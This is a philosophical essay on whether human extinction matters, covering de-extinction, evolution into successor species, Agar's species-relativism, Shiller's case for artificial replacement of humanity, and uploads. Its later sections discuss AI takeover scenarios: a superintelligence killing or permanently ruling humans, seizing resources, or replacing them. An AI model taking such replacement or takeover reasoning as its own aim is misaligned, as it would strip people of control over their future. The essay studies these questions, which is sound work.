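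Slater and Clatterbuck report that Siipi and Finkelman read the interbreeding concept of species as requiring organisms to actually interbreed. This test would exclude the children, even though they resemble us in every way, because nobody born after 2700 can have a child with anyone who died by 2200. Slater and Clatterbuck find it too demanding, since nobody alive today can have a child with Cleopatra, and two women cannot have a child with each other. If potential interbreeding is enough, the children qualify.

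Slater and Clatterbuck, like Siipi and Finkelman, hold that whether de-extinction is possible depends on how we conceive of species. Slater and Clatterbuck add that we should choose a concept to suit our purpose. A doctor in 2700 who wanted to know whether our medical textbooks applied to the children would rightly treat them as Homo sapiens. A taxonomist who insisted on unbroken descent could give them a new name without disputing anything the doctor believed.

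### The dire wolf dispute

In April 2025, the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, starting a dispute about whether the species had returned. Lynch (2026), in *Colossal Disinformation*, summarizes the procedure from the company's press release. Colossal took cells from the blood of grey wolves and edited them at 20 sites in 14 genes. It then moved the edited nuclei into dog eggs whose own nuclei it had removed. Surrogate dogs carried the embryos, and three pups came to term. Fifteen of the edits were dire wolf variants. For the pups' pale coats, Colossal used changes already known to be safe in grey wolves, because variation in the pigment genes that dire wolves relied on can make grey wolves deaf or blind.

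Lynch, a biologist at the University at Buffalo and an open opponent of Colossal, says the company claims "functional de-extinction", which requires only a genetically modified animal that looks and acts like the extinct one. He calls this branding. He also says that he and other critics have faced a public relations campaign to discredit them.

He points out that the edits changed 20 letters out of nearly 2.5 billion. If that were enough to turn one species into another, he argues, every human would be a separate species, since any two of us differ at about six million places. This argument is incomplete, because Colossal could reply that it matters which letters change, not how many. He has a stronger example, in which researchers gave mice a gene variant found in Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. The variant altered the animals' skeletons, but nobody would say that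 archaic humans had returned.

When Lynch wrote in 2026, there was still no paper describing Colossal's methods, and he says nobody can verify its claims without independent genome sequencing. By then the company had added the bluebuck, an extinct antelope, to the species it promises to revive.

In 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature advised calling animals produced by de-extinction "proxies", since no available method would produce a faithful replica of an extinct species. Campbell, in *A case for resurrecting lost species*, explains that the mammoths in Beth Shapiro's book *How to Clone a Mammoth* are also proxies, elephants with a few mammoth genes to help them bear the cold. Shapiro says she doesn't care that they are not real mammoths, because her aim is to restore ecosystems. People who hope for humanity's return have a different aim, and an edited chimpanzee that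 affected ecosystems as we do would not satisfy them.

Lynch thinks that genuine de-extinction is possible in rare conditions, and that it has happened once. The last bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, died in January 2000, but scientists had kept some of her cells. They fused these with eggs from domestic goats, and only one of 439 embryos came to term. Zimmer (2013), in *Bringing Them Back to Life*, dates the birth to 30 July 2003. The kid died within minutes, and Qureshi, in *Reversing extinction*, says the bucardo might count as the first species "to have endured the indignity of going extinct twice". Lynch accepts this case because the preserved cells carried the animal's own inheritance forward. But even if the kid had lived, there would have been no male for her to breed with.

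The children of 2700 are an intermediate case between the bucardo and the dire wolf. Their genomes are entirely human, so the complaint about 20 edits does not apply to them, but nothing in their bodies grew from a human cell. They might therefore not be human by Lynch's standard, even though examining their bodies might not reveal it.

### Frozen embryos and chance duplicates

Now suppose the last humans left frozen embryos instead of data, and the machines thaw them in 2700. These children would have human mitochondria and would descend from human parents in the ordinary biological sense. It is no longer obvious that the species was ever extinct. Odenbaugh cites Ben Novak's proposal that a species with no living animals but with preserved cells capable of reproduction is torpid rather than extinct.

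On this view, if the freezers lost power in 2450, 250 years after the last human died, Homo sapiens would go extinct only then. That may be the right way to date a species' extinction, but few people in 2199 would take much comfort in knowing that their species would outlive them in a freezer. They might take comfort if they expected somebody to thaw the embryos, but then they would be thinking of the children who would be born, not of the species' survival in the meantime.

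In the opposite variation, the machines do nothing, and millions of years later evolution happens to produce creatures genetically identical to humans but with no link to us. Hull discusses a similar case, in which a species of wild turkey gives rise to birds genetically identical to the dodo. He reads several leading taxonomists as counting these birds and the dodo as two species. The philosopher Philip Kitcher disagrees about a less far-fetched case, a lizard species that naturalists believed arose when two others hybridized. He sees no biological purpose in using a different name if that species died out and a second hybridization produced indistinguishable lizards.

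If Kitcher's reasoning extends to us, the chance duplicates are Homo sapiens, and they have everything that makes our lives valuable to us as individuals. Yet they would not be our heirs, and we would be no more responsible for their existence than for that of intelligent aliens. The children of 2700, by contrast, exist because people in our time stored genomes for them, and they could read our books. Non-human persons would have the same connection with us if we had planned for them and left them our libraries.

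### Children who know nothing of the past

If the machines kept our libraries locked and never mentioned us, the children would have to reinvent farming, writing and medicine. Finneron-Burns quotes a related case from Frick, in which human generations follow one another but each starts from scratch, without knowing that the one before it existed. Frick says that the species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Finneron-Burns thinks the loss probably includes people's connections with earlier and later generations and their knowledge of what those people did or will do.

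In Frick's case, each generation is born to the one before, so Hull would agree that Homo sapiens continues. In one version of our story, the machines teach the children our languages and history, and the children argue about Plato, repair the telescopes and finish some of our symphonies. Their lineage has a gap of 500 years, but far more of what most people hope to pass on survives than in Frick's case. Anyone who would prefer this future to Frick's, given equally happy lives in both, cares more about passing on culture than about unbroken descent.

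That preference does not show that descent is worthless. It also does not show that the heirs could be of any species, because the people in both futures are human or nearly so. To test whether species also matters, we have to imagine the machines teaching the same languages and history to non-human children.

### What would come back

| Lost in 2200 | Would the children of 2700 restore it? | Would equally happy non-human persons restore it? |
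|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens | Yes, unless a species needs an unbroken line of living members | No |
| A population of persons | Yes, if the machines raise them well | Yes, on the same condition |
| Languages, arts and sciences | In part, if records survive and someone teaches them | In part, on the same condition |
| Unfinished projects | Those that can wait 500 years | Mostly the same ones |
| The people who died | No | No |
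| The lives people would have led from 2200 to 2700 | No | No |
| An unbroken chain of generations | No | No |

How much the gap matters depends on why we thought extinction was bad. Beckstead, Singer and Wage say that by far the worst thing about it is the absence of future generations. If people could live on Earth for millions more years, a gap of five centuries would take away only a small part of that future, and a reliable store of genomes would be extremely valuable. The store would be worth much less to someone dying in 2200, because the children created from it might finish her research but would not prolong her life.

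Slater and Clatterbuck worry that if people thought extinction was reversible, they would stop taking care to prevent it, since protecting a species would only prevent a gap in its existence. There are already signs of this. Lynch reports that US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum responded to the dire wolf announcement by saying it was time to fundamentally change how we think about conservation. Relying on stored genomes would be even more reckless for humans, because nobody can yet make a human from a genome, and nobody would be left to try again if the machines failed.

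Suppose the alien astronomer who watched us die out lands in 2700 and can direct the machines to raise either human children or equally happy persons of another species. On the membership claim, the same happiness counts for more in a human life, so she should choose the humans, provided that they would be Homo sapiens. The claim also implies that if one of these children broke her arm, the astronomer would have to settle the dispute between Hull and his critics before she knew how much the pain mattered, which is very hard to believe. A defender could avoid this implication by treating Homo sapiens as a kind, but she would have to abandon the view of species that most biologists hold.

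Partiality gives the astronomer no reason to choose either group, because neither is her own. The last humans could have had such a reason. A couple who stored their genomes in 2190 might have thought of the future children as something like grandchildren, and hoped that somebody would raise them. If the astronomer had promised the couple that she would, she should keep her promise, but she would have the same duty if she had promised to look after a non-human people they had grown fond of.

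The species-value claim gives her a reason to choose the humans if the children would restore the very thing that was valuable. Slater and Clatterbuck give a reason to doubt that they would. If the Mona Lisa burned, a replica accurate to the last molecule would be as pleasant to look at, but Leonardo would not have painted it. Part of a species' value may similarly lie in its long and independent history, which nobody can manufacture. Sandler, in a 2013 article they quote, also says that reviving a long-extinct species does not by itself re-establish its value.

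A defender of the children could compare Homo sapiens to a symphony instead. An orchestra that plays from the score after 500 years of silence performs the same work, even if the old ways of playing it are lost. The choice between the symphony and the painting again depends on what a species is, since the symphony suits a kind and the painting suits a lineage. If the painting is the better comparison, what was valuable is gone for good. Cohen's bias in favour of keeping existing things would then have been a reason to prevent the extinction, but it would give the astronomer no reason to make a copy in 2700.

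A personist would tell the astronomer to choose whichever group was likely to live better. The human children might do better because our tools, houses and medical books would suit them, or worse because the first of them would grow up with no human adults to learn from. If the prospects were equal, the personist would be just as content with the non-humans and could tell the astronomer to toss a coin.

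## Descendants who no longer belong to Homo sapiens

Homo sapiens could disappear even if every human being lived a full life and raised children, because our descendants could change so much that they counted as another species. This is the reverse of the story of the stored genomes, in which everyone died but the species may have come back. In Torres's terms, Homo sapiens would have undergone terminal extinction but not final extinction, since it would have left successors.

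### How a species can end without anyone dying early

Each generation differs slightly from the one before, because mutations arise and some spread. A person could have children with someone born a few centuries earlier or later, but the differences add up, and people born a million years from now might be unable to have children with us. By the interbreeding test they would then be a different species, although no mother would ever have borne a child of another species. Latin turned into Italian in the same way, with every mother and child able to understand each other. Biologists who hold that a lineage stays one species until it splits would still count these people as Homo sapiens.

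Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, puts the age of Homo sapiens at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years. Writers on extinction often assume that a mammal species lasts about a million years, though estimates vary widely, and fossils do not always show whether a species died out or evolved into another. We cannot predict from an average when our own species will end, but the average suggests that Homo sapiens will not last for most of the time in which life on Earth is possible. Any descendants we have in the remote future will therefore probably not belong to our species.

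Technology could produce such descendants sooner. According to *should we rage rage against dying mites*, a page from CSER (a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk), genetics and artificial intelligence now drive change far faster than natural selection does. Even cautious people expect the transformation to take only centuries, which is very little time by Darwinian standards.

Finneron-Burns thinks that a species that evolved from ours would probably have even higher capacities, because of the way evolution works. This is too hopeful, because natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and Bostrom's list of disasters includes humans evolving to be very numerous and unintelligent. To test fairly whether species membership matters, we have to assume that the descendants are persons who live as well as humans would have lived in their place.

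### The argument from gradual change

With that stipulation, gradual change supplies an argument against the species-value claim.

1. If the existence of Homo sapiens has great final value, then its ending is very bad, however it comes about.
2. It would not be very bad if Homo sapiens slowly changed into equally good descendants.
3. So the existence of Homo sapiens does not have great final value.

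Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk comes close to this argument. In a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom rejects the assumption that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". He says that if we evolved or modified ourselves until we could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk would agree, and takes this as a sign that the species itself is not what they want to preserve.

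Bostrom does not welcome every gradual change. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, quotes his category of "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses the things we value. Højme asks which values we could expect different future kinds of humanity to share. That question matters for predicting what our descendants will be like, but the argument requires only that some possible descendants have lives as good as ours.

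Someone who thinks the species has great final value can object that this argument is circular, because nobody who holds that view will grant that the gradual change is harmless. We can test the judgement that it is harmless by asking what we would do to stop the change. Suppose a clinic could compare every embryo with a record of today's human genomes and reverse any mutation that would help move the population away from Homo sapiens. The procedure is cheap and safe, and it makes nobody's life better or worse. If the species has great final value, we have a strong reason to keep the clinic running for a million years, but most people would surely find it hard to see why we should.

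The defender might also deny that it is always bad when a valuable thing ends. Frick's example is a concert, which is supposed to end. But the defender would then have to explain why a species should end by turning into another, and holding that view would leave them no reason to prefer a human future to one inhabited by our changed descendants.

### If the lineage carries the value

A better reply is that the value belongs to the lineage, which continues through the gradual change. The change then destroys nothing valuable, whereas a nuclear war that killed everyone would end the lineage and destroy its value. This reply is consistent, and it fits the view that species are historical individuals. It also explains why we might care more about our own remote descendants than about equally good strangers from another star.

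The human lineage runs back through earlier species of Homo to apes, fish and single cells, and if it continues after us, Homo sapiens is only one stretch of it. A defender who values the lineage rather than the species has given up the claim that this stretch has special value. She might say that the lineage became valuable when its members became persons, but then she is relying on personhood again. If she says instead that it was always valuable, it would stay valuable even if our descendants lost their reason and lived like baboons, an outcome few people who hope for humanity's survival would settle for.

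### If the loss is outweighed

The defender could instead hold that something valuable is lost in the gradual change, but that something else makes up for it. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things allows for this because it is not absolute. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, adds that people need not agree about how much extra value is needed to override the bias.

In our case, however, the descendants' lives are only as good as human lives would have been, so there is no extra welfare to outweigh the loss of the human species. The new species might have final value of its own, equal to that of the old one. That would make up for the loss, but an unrelated species of persons would make up for it just as well. Otherwise the defender has to say that the loss is small. This may be true, and it is compatible with the argument, which is only that the value of the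 human species is not great.

### Agar's species-relativism

The remaining option is to deny that the change would be harmless. Nicholas Agar gives the fullest case for resisting a posthuman future in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or near the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the book, defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. Blackford reports that Agar is thinking of minds far beyond Einstein's, runners far faster than Usain Bolt, and lives far longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

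Agar calls his position species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
2. What members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
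3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

Because the argument is only about what "may" happen, Agar adds a precautionary principle, under which the enhancers must show that the bad outcomes can be avoided. The same post objects that such a principle has no definite content until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what we should do about it.

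Agar's best examples concern relationships. Davies describes a couple in which one partner greatly enhances her mind and the other does not. She loses interest in much of what they enjoyed together, and her love for him becomes more like an adult's love for a child. If both enhance, Agar expects their interests to diverge. He also uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into emotionless "pod people". The pod people are glad to be rid of their emotions. Agar doesn't think their existence is objectively bad, but he thinks a human would be making a mistake by becoming one.

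In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar writes that being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior, but that it would be wrong for him to become either, given what he values. In his view, we care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, and a mind that had outgrown human concerns might find them worthless.

### Whether species explains the loss

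Agar defines a species by interbreeding, and thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create reproductive barriers. Blackford doubts this. The barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological, and may be no greater than those between people of different cultures or classes today. Someone who lived for a thousand years could still have children with someone who did not. Agar's worries about very long lives, for example that we would fear death more and drift away from the people we love, would apply to such a person even though she still belonged to Homo sapiens.

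Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, adds that the interbreeding test may become obsolete if most reproduction happens in a petri dish. She suggests that Agar could treat a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction". That might preserve his point about shared values, but a group that passes on a way of life could include adopted members of any biological species.

Davies thinks the argument works better without appealing to species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and have good reason to guard against it, even though ruthless capitalists are human. Someone troubled by all his emotions might not lose much by becoming a pod person. In both cases, a value matters because of its importance to the individual rather than because it is typical of the species. Davies also doubts Agar's predictions. A music-lover with an enhanced mind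 might give up Bach for more complex music, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband.

Human values also don't always favour staying as we are. In an earlier article, Agar argued that a dog's superior nose gives us no reason to adopt a dog's values, so a posthuman's superior intellect gives us no reason to adopt a posthuman's. Hughes and Bostrom (2007), two defenders of enhancement, replied in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. Bostrom agrees with Agar's point but says that our own values include some that only posthumans could fully realize. Most of us want to stay healthy, for example, and Bostrom estimates that without lethal diseases people would live about a thousand years on average. Agar can reply that satisfying this value might mean sacrificing others we hold.

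The larger difficulty is that our descendants could lose what we value without becoming a new species, or become a new species without losing it. Readers in the year 7000 may belong to Homo sapiens and find Austen as remote as we find Sumerian records. A rearranged chromosome might also leave our descendants unable to interbreed with us but still able to enjoy Austen. If we would regret the first future more, we care about the novels and the sensibility they appeal to rather than the species boundary.

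Even if Agar is right about everything else, his argument does not establish the species-value claim. His reasons hold for humans because of what humans value, so they are agent-relative, like Williams's loyalty. He doesn't say that a posthuman world would be impartially worse. He also mainly addresses people who might be enhanced themselves. When an opponent pointed out that children born into a posthuman society would never have to give up a human life, Agar conceded the point.

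### Three routes to the same descendants

Suppose there is a population of persons who cannot have children with anyone like us, and whose lives are as good as ours by their standards and by our own. They might have come about in any of three ways. Natural selection might have produced them over a million years, or about 40,000 generations. Parents might have edited their children's genes a little at a time for ten generations, or about 250 years. Or engineers might have made all the changes at once, so that human parents raised children of another species.

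Many people would accept the slow natural change but be alarmed by the single engineered generation. Since the result is the same, their reactions must differ because of the speed, the choice or the break between parents and children.

A bad result is still bad if it comes about gradually. Agar observes that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. But a sudden change has drawbacks of its own. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents cannot relate to children whose minds far surpass theirs. He thinks there is nothing wrong with preferring human children for this reason, though he would accept posthuman ones if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse. If the editing were spread over ten generations, each child could be about as close to her parents as children usually are. *Weak transhumanism* defends a path of this kind, in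 which moderate steps eventually lead to radical enhancement.

These drawbacks depend on how much the parents' and children's minds differ. If the engineered children differed from their parents only in a rearranged chromosome, the parents might notice nothing until a daughter tried to have children with a man who hadn't been engineered. Yet parents can struggle to understand a child prodigy who belongs to their own species.

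A fast change could also leave two populations living side by side. Blackford worries that humans and posthumans might not feel the spontaneous empathy that people now feel for one another, and that cooperation could break down. Bronstein points out that the world's poor, who often cannot get treatment for malaria, would have no access to enhancement. These are strong reasons to go slowly, but they concern hostility and injustice, which have been common between human groups without any difference of species.

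Choice matters because parents and engineers are responsible for their mistakes, while nobody is to blame for what natural selection does. But an unchosen change is not more likely to go well. Blackford cites Allen Buchanan's point that evolution is bound to produce poor designs. For example, it does little to remove genes that harm people after they have had children, which is one reason we decline in old age. People could try to correct such faults by editing genes carefully.

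Choice also raises a question of consent that natural selection does not. Genetic editing would end Homo sapiens only if everybody's descendants took part, or if the people who refused left no descendants. The scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that humanity would instead split, with one part perfecting human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". To prevent such a split, somebody might have to force unwilling parents to edit their children. That would be seriously wrong, but it would be just as wrong if the edits kept the children within the species.

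Only one of the three differences, broken parentage, bears on what a species is. However heavily engineers edited an embryo conceived by two human parents, the child would still descend from us. If they wrote the genome from scratch, the child would have no genetic parents, and a defender who values the lineage could say that the lineage had ended. A couple who wanted their own descendants might feel that loss keenly.

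The couple could feel the same regret just as strongly if the engineers had written ordinary human genomes. The children would then differ from our other descendants only in having no ancestors. So the couple's regret is about kinship, and it need not last, since people who adopt a child do not usually keep thinking of her as the end of their family.

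## Artificial successors

Artificial successors would be persons that people built, living in computers or robot bodies. They would have no human cells or human parents, and no biologist would count them as Homo sapiens. A child with a genome that engineers wrote from scratch would still eat, grow old and perhaps have children, but artificial successors need not do any of these things.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

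Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should arrange our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

1. We will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, without faults such as cruelty, hopeless desires and bodies that wear out. Their lives could be much better than ours.
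2. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on such creatures instead of on humans.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Replacing ourselves need not cost us much, since each human generation could simply be smaller than the last.
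5. So once we can build such creatures, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to them.

Shiller derives the third premise from a more widely accepted principle, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. To avoid Johnson's puzzle about future generations, this principle has to hold even when our choices affect who is born, so it must concern the level of well-being of future people, whoever they are. Shiller sees no good reason why such a principle should forbid us to lower that level but not require us to raise it.

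Shiller does not propose coercing anyone, encouraging suicide or forbidding people to have children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent thing". This makes the proposal much milder than it sounds. On his terms, nobody could stop people from having children, and the human race would survive if even a few thousand continued to do so.

People who doubt that machines can be conscious deny the first premise. Shiller calls this reasonable, but points out that it doesn't answer the moral question, since better evidence about minds could force the doubters to reconsider. The second premise fails if there is room for everyone. Successors who lived in space or needed very little land could flourish without humans dying out. Even on a crowded Earth, the premise may show only that there should be fewer humans. Shiller allows that we could keep a token number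 in small communities for the sake of diversity.

A contractualist can deny the third premise, because people who never exist have no complaint about not existing. Frick cannot deny it, since he agrees that if somebody will exist in any case, it is better for that to be someone with a better life. Like Cohen, he objects that the argument also needs the premise that humanity has no value that a substitute could not carry. Shiller finds it hard to see what this value might be. He considers naturalness, which nobody could build into an artificial creature, and dismisses it as ad hoc. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things is a better candidate, because it does not depend on any quality that we have and our successors lack.

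Handfield's example of a scientist whose work nobody will finish casts doubt on the fourth premise. Shiller answers that the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die.

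The argument applies to more than humans. If our artificial successors could design still better creatures, they should step aside in turn. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. He accepts that sceptics may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

### Killing and dispossession

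Most people who fear replacement by machines imagine machines that kill us or take control of the world, not Shiller's gradual decline. They can object to both without mentioning species. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes an alien fleet that plans to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, but Alexander thinks almost anyone would want us to defeat them. He compares us to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and says it would be very strange to call that preference racist. The aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property, which do not belong only to humans.

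People can be dispossessed without anyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone's death. People who lost control of their future in this way would have a serious complaint even if *Homo sapiens* lasted for another million years.

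Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks what would be bad about extinction caused by a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On these views, it would be horrendous if the machine killed eight billion people with drones or engineered diseases, but nothing bad would have happened if it persuaded everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to have no children, and the species died out over 120 years. A painless, instantaneous killing is harder to judge, because equivalence theorists disagree about whether death harms someone who never feels it coming. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

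On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad because there would be no more happy lives, art or science, so even voluntary extinction would be a tragedy. Some defenders of these views estimate that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, and a loss on that scale would far exceed the deaths of everyone now alive. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, for example because human misery and the destruction of nature would stop. But most of them agree that it would be terrible for a machine to kill us.

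Torres mainly considers a superintelligence that has no moral value of its own. If it had such value, equivalence theorists should not change their verdict, since it would still have killed the same people. Many further-loss theorists would have much less to regret, because the machine could supply the happy lives and the science. On Bostrom's broad definition of "humanity", human extinction would not have occurred, and Torres says the event would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. A pessimist who welcomes extinction because existence involves suffering should presumably hope that the machine feels nothing. Only a further-loss theorist who counts Homo sapiens itself among the losses needs to appeal to species membership.

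### Whether the successors would be persons

In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed artificial heirs as insurance against human extinction. According to Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, they regard extinction as tragic and do not recommend replacement as an ideal. They want heirs in case something like runaway climate change or a pandemic kills us.

They also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed us might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor, depending on what it was like. Erler thinks this is unlikely. In the standard scenarios, the machine is not conscious and pursues a goal people gave it in a way nobody intended, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. Its designers would have built it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities that make a successor worth having. This argument is persuasive about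 the machines most likely to kill us, but it is not an objection to a successor that does have those qualities.

Erler also doubts that artificial heirs would work as insurance against a hostile superintelligence. The superintelligence might want the heirs' computing power for itself and prevent anyone from switching them on. If the heirs were strong enough to stop it, they could presumably have saved us as well.

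Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for heirs that have no conscious experience. Such heirs might still acquire knowledge or produce excellent work, and some philosophers think these things are good for whoever has them, regardless of how they feel. Erler asks how many of us would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make progress in every field while nobody is aware of it. He doubts that either would have much value. If a machine could reason and keep track of itself without experiencing anything, it would not be a person in the sense that matters here.

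Alexander too thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He would be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, not one hive mind. He also worries that a machine built ruthlessly for one goal might lack music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. These are doubts about what artificial minds would be like, and someone could have the same doubts about aliens, or about our own descendants if they had changed enough.

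### A calculation with personhood and species

Someone who would rather have humans than machines may not know whether she doubts that the machines are persons or cares about the species. We can separate the two with a simple calculation. Let the value of the human future be 1, and let

- *p* be the chance that the successors are conscious persons,
- *q* be how good their future would be compared with ours, if they are persons,
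- *s* be the share of our future's value that depends on its belonging to Homo sapiens.

Successors cannot supply the share *s*, so they can match or improve on only the remaining 1 − *s*. The expected value of their future is

*p* × *q* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose there is an even chance that artificial successors are persons, and that if they are, their future would be twice as good as ours. If *s* is 0, their future has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, the same as ours. If *s* is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of our future's value depends on the species, theirs has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and we should prefer our own. The table gives the *q* at which the two futures are equally good.

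| Chance that the successors are persons | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

Serious doubt about whether the machines are persons matters much more than a modest species value. If we are 90% sure that they are not persons, their future has to be ten times as good as ours before we should prefer it, whereas if a fifth of our future's value depends on the species, theirs has to be only a quarter better. Species value could rule out Shiller's proposal by itself only if *s* were close to 1, in which case human happiness, friendship and discovery would be worth almost nothing apart from the species that had them.

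The formula makes several assumptions. It assigns zero value to a future without persons, although machines that could suffer without being persons might make the world worse than an empty one. It treats human survival as certain. If humans had only an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the successors faced no such risk, the two futures would again be equal, at 0.8, even with *s* at 0.2. It also gives no value to the successors' own lineage. If that lineage were worth as much as ours, the successors' expected value would rise from 0.8 to 0.5 × (1.6 + 0.2) = 0.9.

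Shiller thinks that if preserving a species has value in itself, a token population would probably be enough. A small human community could then keep the whole 0.2 while nearly all resources went to the successors, for a total of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. So someone who values the species for its own sake has a reason to insist that some humans remain, but not that they remain in charge or in large numbers.

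The most doubtful assumption is that we should decide by expected value. If *q* were 100, the formula would favour replacement even if the successors had only a 2 per cent chance of being persons, although we would then almost certainly be leaving the Earth to machines that were not persons. Many people would refuse that gamble even if they thought species did not matter. The formula also leaves out agent-relative reasons, such as Williams's loyalty, and rights, so it cannot justify killing or robbing anyone.

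It also does not allow for waiting. Suppose we could find out, without any loss, whether the machines were persons, and would step aside only if they were. With *s* at 0, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With *s* at 0.2, it is worth 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. Both figures are higher than the value of either replacing ourselves now or ruling out replacement forever. People who disagree about the value of the species can therefore agree that nobody should hand over the world before we understand artificial minds much better.

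### Uploads

Uploads (human minds copied to computers) fall between human descendants and artificial strangers. Each would have a human being's memories, character and attachments but none of that person's cells.

Whether uploading kills anyone depends on what a person is. Suppose a scanner destroys a woman's brain as it copies it. Many philosophers think that we survive through psychological continuity, a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. If they are right, and the computer can continue the chain, she wakes up inside it. If she is instead a living human animal, she dies, and something else has her memories. If everyone now alive were uploaded this way, no one would die in the first case, and all eight billion people would die in the second.

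Erler calls extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but the individuals who belonged to it live on. He also notes that if we can define mental states entirely by what they do, an upload might be psychologically continuous with the woman and yet feel nothing. She would then have survived human extinction without ever being aware of it. Erler does not find the assumptions behind this fully persuasive, and few people would want to survive in that way.

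An upload may be more likely to be conscious than a machine with an entirely new design, because it copies the organization of a brain that was conscious. This reasoning holds only if consciousness depends on organization. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living cells should be equally doubtful about both.

Suppose that everyone uploads willingly, survives as the same person, and is conscious and happy. Homo sapiens has ended, since no living organism descends from us, but nobody has died. If the species has great final value, this is a disaster. Someone might well regret that nobody will swim in the sea or give birth again, but those are losses in people's lives, and we should count them in *q*. It is much harder to find a further loss that belongs to the species.

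Torres would resist treating uploads as a reassuring case. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) says that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist. That is correct if we are asking only about Homo sapiens. But to someone who expects to be uploaded, becoming a posthuman is very different from dying and being replaced by one.

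*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) uses the example of the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated at length when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Someone who wants that may be hoping for the survival of persons, and perhaps of himself, with little interest in whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

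Alexander doubts that humans and machines will merge unless somebody makes a special effort. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a computer first beat Garry Kasparov, a chess grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the human no longer adds anything. He expects that by the time anyone can fuse a brain with an AI, the AI will do better by itself. If he is right, uploads might survive alongside AIs that were never human, but they would probably not run the world.

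### The charge of speciesism against Musk

The best-known public quarrel about artificial successors took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalls Google's co-founder Larry Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans. Page might describe this private conversation differently.

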